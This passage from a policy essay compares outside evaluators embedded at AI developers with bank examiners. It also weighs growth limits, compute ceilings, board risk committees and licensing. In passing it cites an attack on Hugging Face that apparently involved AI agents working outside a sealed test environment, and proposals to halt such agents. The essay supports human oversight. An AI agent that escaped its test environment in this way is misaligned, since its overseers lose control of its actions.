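Testing a finished model is too late to catch many dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because OpenAI has hired it as an assessor, but the events of that summer support its argument.

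Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most detailed so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes its terms:

- Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.
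- Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

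OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible partners doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to accept, but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

| | Resident bank examiners | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The supervisor | The developer |
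| Who pays | Government agencies, partly through compulsory fees on banks | The developer, or the evaluator's own funds |
| What they can see | Almost anything | What the agreement allows |
| What they can do | Issue findings, lower ratings, lead the agency to an order | Publish, subject to redactions |
| Can the firm end the arrangement? | No | Probably, when the agreement expires or by withdrawing |

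The number of reviewers also matters. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces.

Evaluators could nevertheless help a risk committee a lot. Directors who met METR's staff without the chief executive present would have a source of information that neither the chief executive nor the company's risk officer controls. But the information helps only if someone acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Bank examiners had far more power than these evaluators, and Silicon Valley Bank still failed after examiners had documented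 its main weaknesses.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose closing some of the gap by contract. All the developers would contribute to a fund that pays the evaluators. Disputes would go first to a senior manager, then to the board and then to an outside body, and somebody who does not report to the chief executive could halt certain actions. They cite the New York Clearing House, an association of banks that, long before the United States had a central bank, examined its members when rumours spread. It published its findings and suspended or expelled members that failed. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

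But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a developer facing a costly stop could pull out. A licensing requirement would be harder to escape. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published the same month, is weaker. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed the deadline.

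### A growth limit for an AI developer

A supervisor could impose a version of Wells Fargo's growth limit on an AI developer. It could bar the developer from running a training run larger than its last one, or from adding customers, until outside reviewers confirmed that the developer had fixed a named weakness. BaFin's cap on N26's new customers is a precedent for restricting customer growth.

A limit on customers would be easy to measure and would cost the company revenue, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no customers. A limit on training addresses future models. In a 2023 survey of experts, 80 percent of respondents supported a similar restraint, agreeing that developers should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually.

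A ceiling on computing power is less reliable than one on assets. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, a developer that obeyed a fixed limit for two years could then train a model that would have needed four times the limit at the start. The supervisor would have to lower the ceiling over time or combine it with other limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three things that an outside body might halt: training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and agents working outside a sealed test environment. Halting such agents would have been the most relevant to the July attack, and it would not affect most of the company's products.

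The penalty would also hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Wells Fargo. The bank stayed the same size for seven years and remained one of America's largest, but an AI developer under a similar limit for even one year might lose its place at the frontier. That gives its executives a strong reason to repair their controls quickly, but it may also make a supervisor reluctant to impose the limit. The limit would also send business to rivals that might be less careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want such stops to take effect only once enough developers have agreed to them. Participants at a workshop linked to the 2023 survey warned that cooperation between developers could raise antitrust problems, which is another reason to prefer a law.

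### Adopt now, wait for a supervisor, or leave it alone

Supporters of adopting the bank rules now can argue that they would cost little compared with computing. A risk and audit staff of 200, at $1 million a year each, would cost $1 billion over five years. That is about 0.2 percent of the computing deals Anthropic signed in eleven months, which were worth up to $517 billion by an estimate in The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Companies would also not need to wait for Congress, and auditors and directors already know the structure.

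The Dodd-Frank mandate's lack of effect at banks is also weaker evidence against a board risk committee at AI developers. The banks mostly moved existing oversight to a new committee, whereas some AI developers describe no board committee that oversees their models.

Others think a committee is useful only if a supervisor backs it, and the bank evidence mostly supports them. Closer supervision was associated with safer loans, whereas the committee mandate had no clear effect, and Wells Fargo ended its sales targets only under outside pressure. With a supervisor in place, a cautious director can also warn an impatient chief executive that the company will lose permission to release its next model, while an embedded evaluator can only threaten to embarrass the company.

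The case against applying the bank model to AI developers is that it could create false comfort and waste time. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the three lines model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." Bank trading managers may have become less careful once a CRO was responsible for risk, and AI researchers could do the same. Schuett also counts it as a benefit that the model might help companies avoid overly burdensome regulation. This could harm the public if lawmakers mistake a new committee for a solution and put off a law that would have done more. Safety researchers, who are scarce, would also spend part of their week preparing papers for directors.

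The evidence for these harms is thin, since it comes mainly from one study of banks' derivatives whose findings have other explanations. But the danger of mistaking a committee for restraint is serious enough to justify a condition for accepting a company's account of its controls. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept such an account only if it named who decides, gave a date and a figure that outsiders could check, and described a means of stopping that somebody had used or tested. If a developer has never stopped anything, they would rather it said so than described its procedures.
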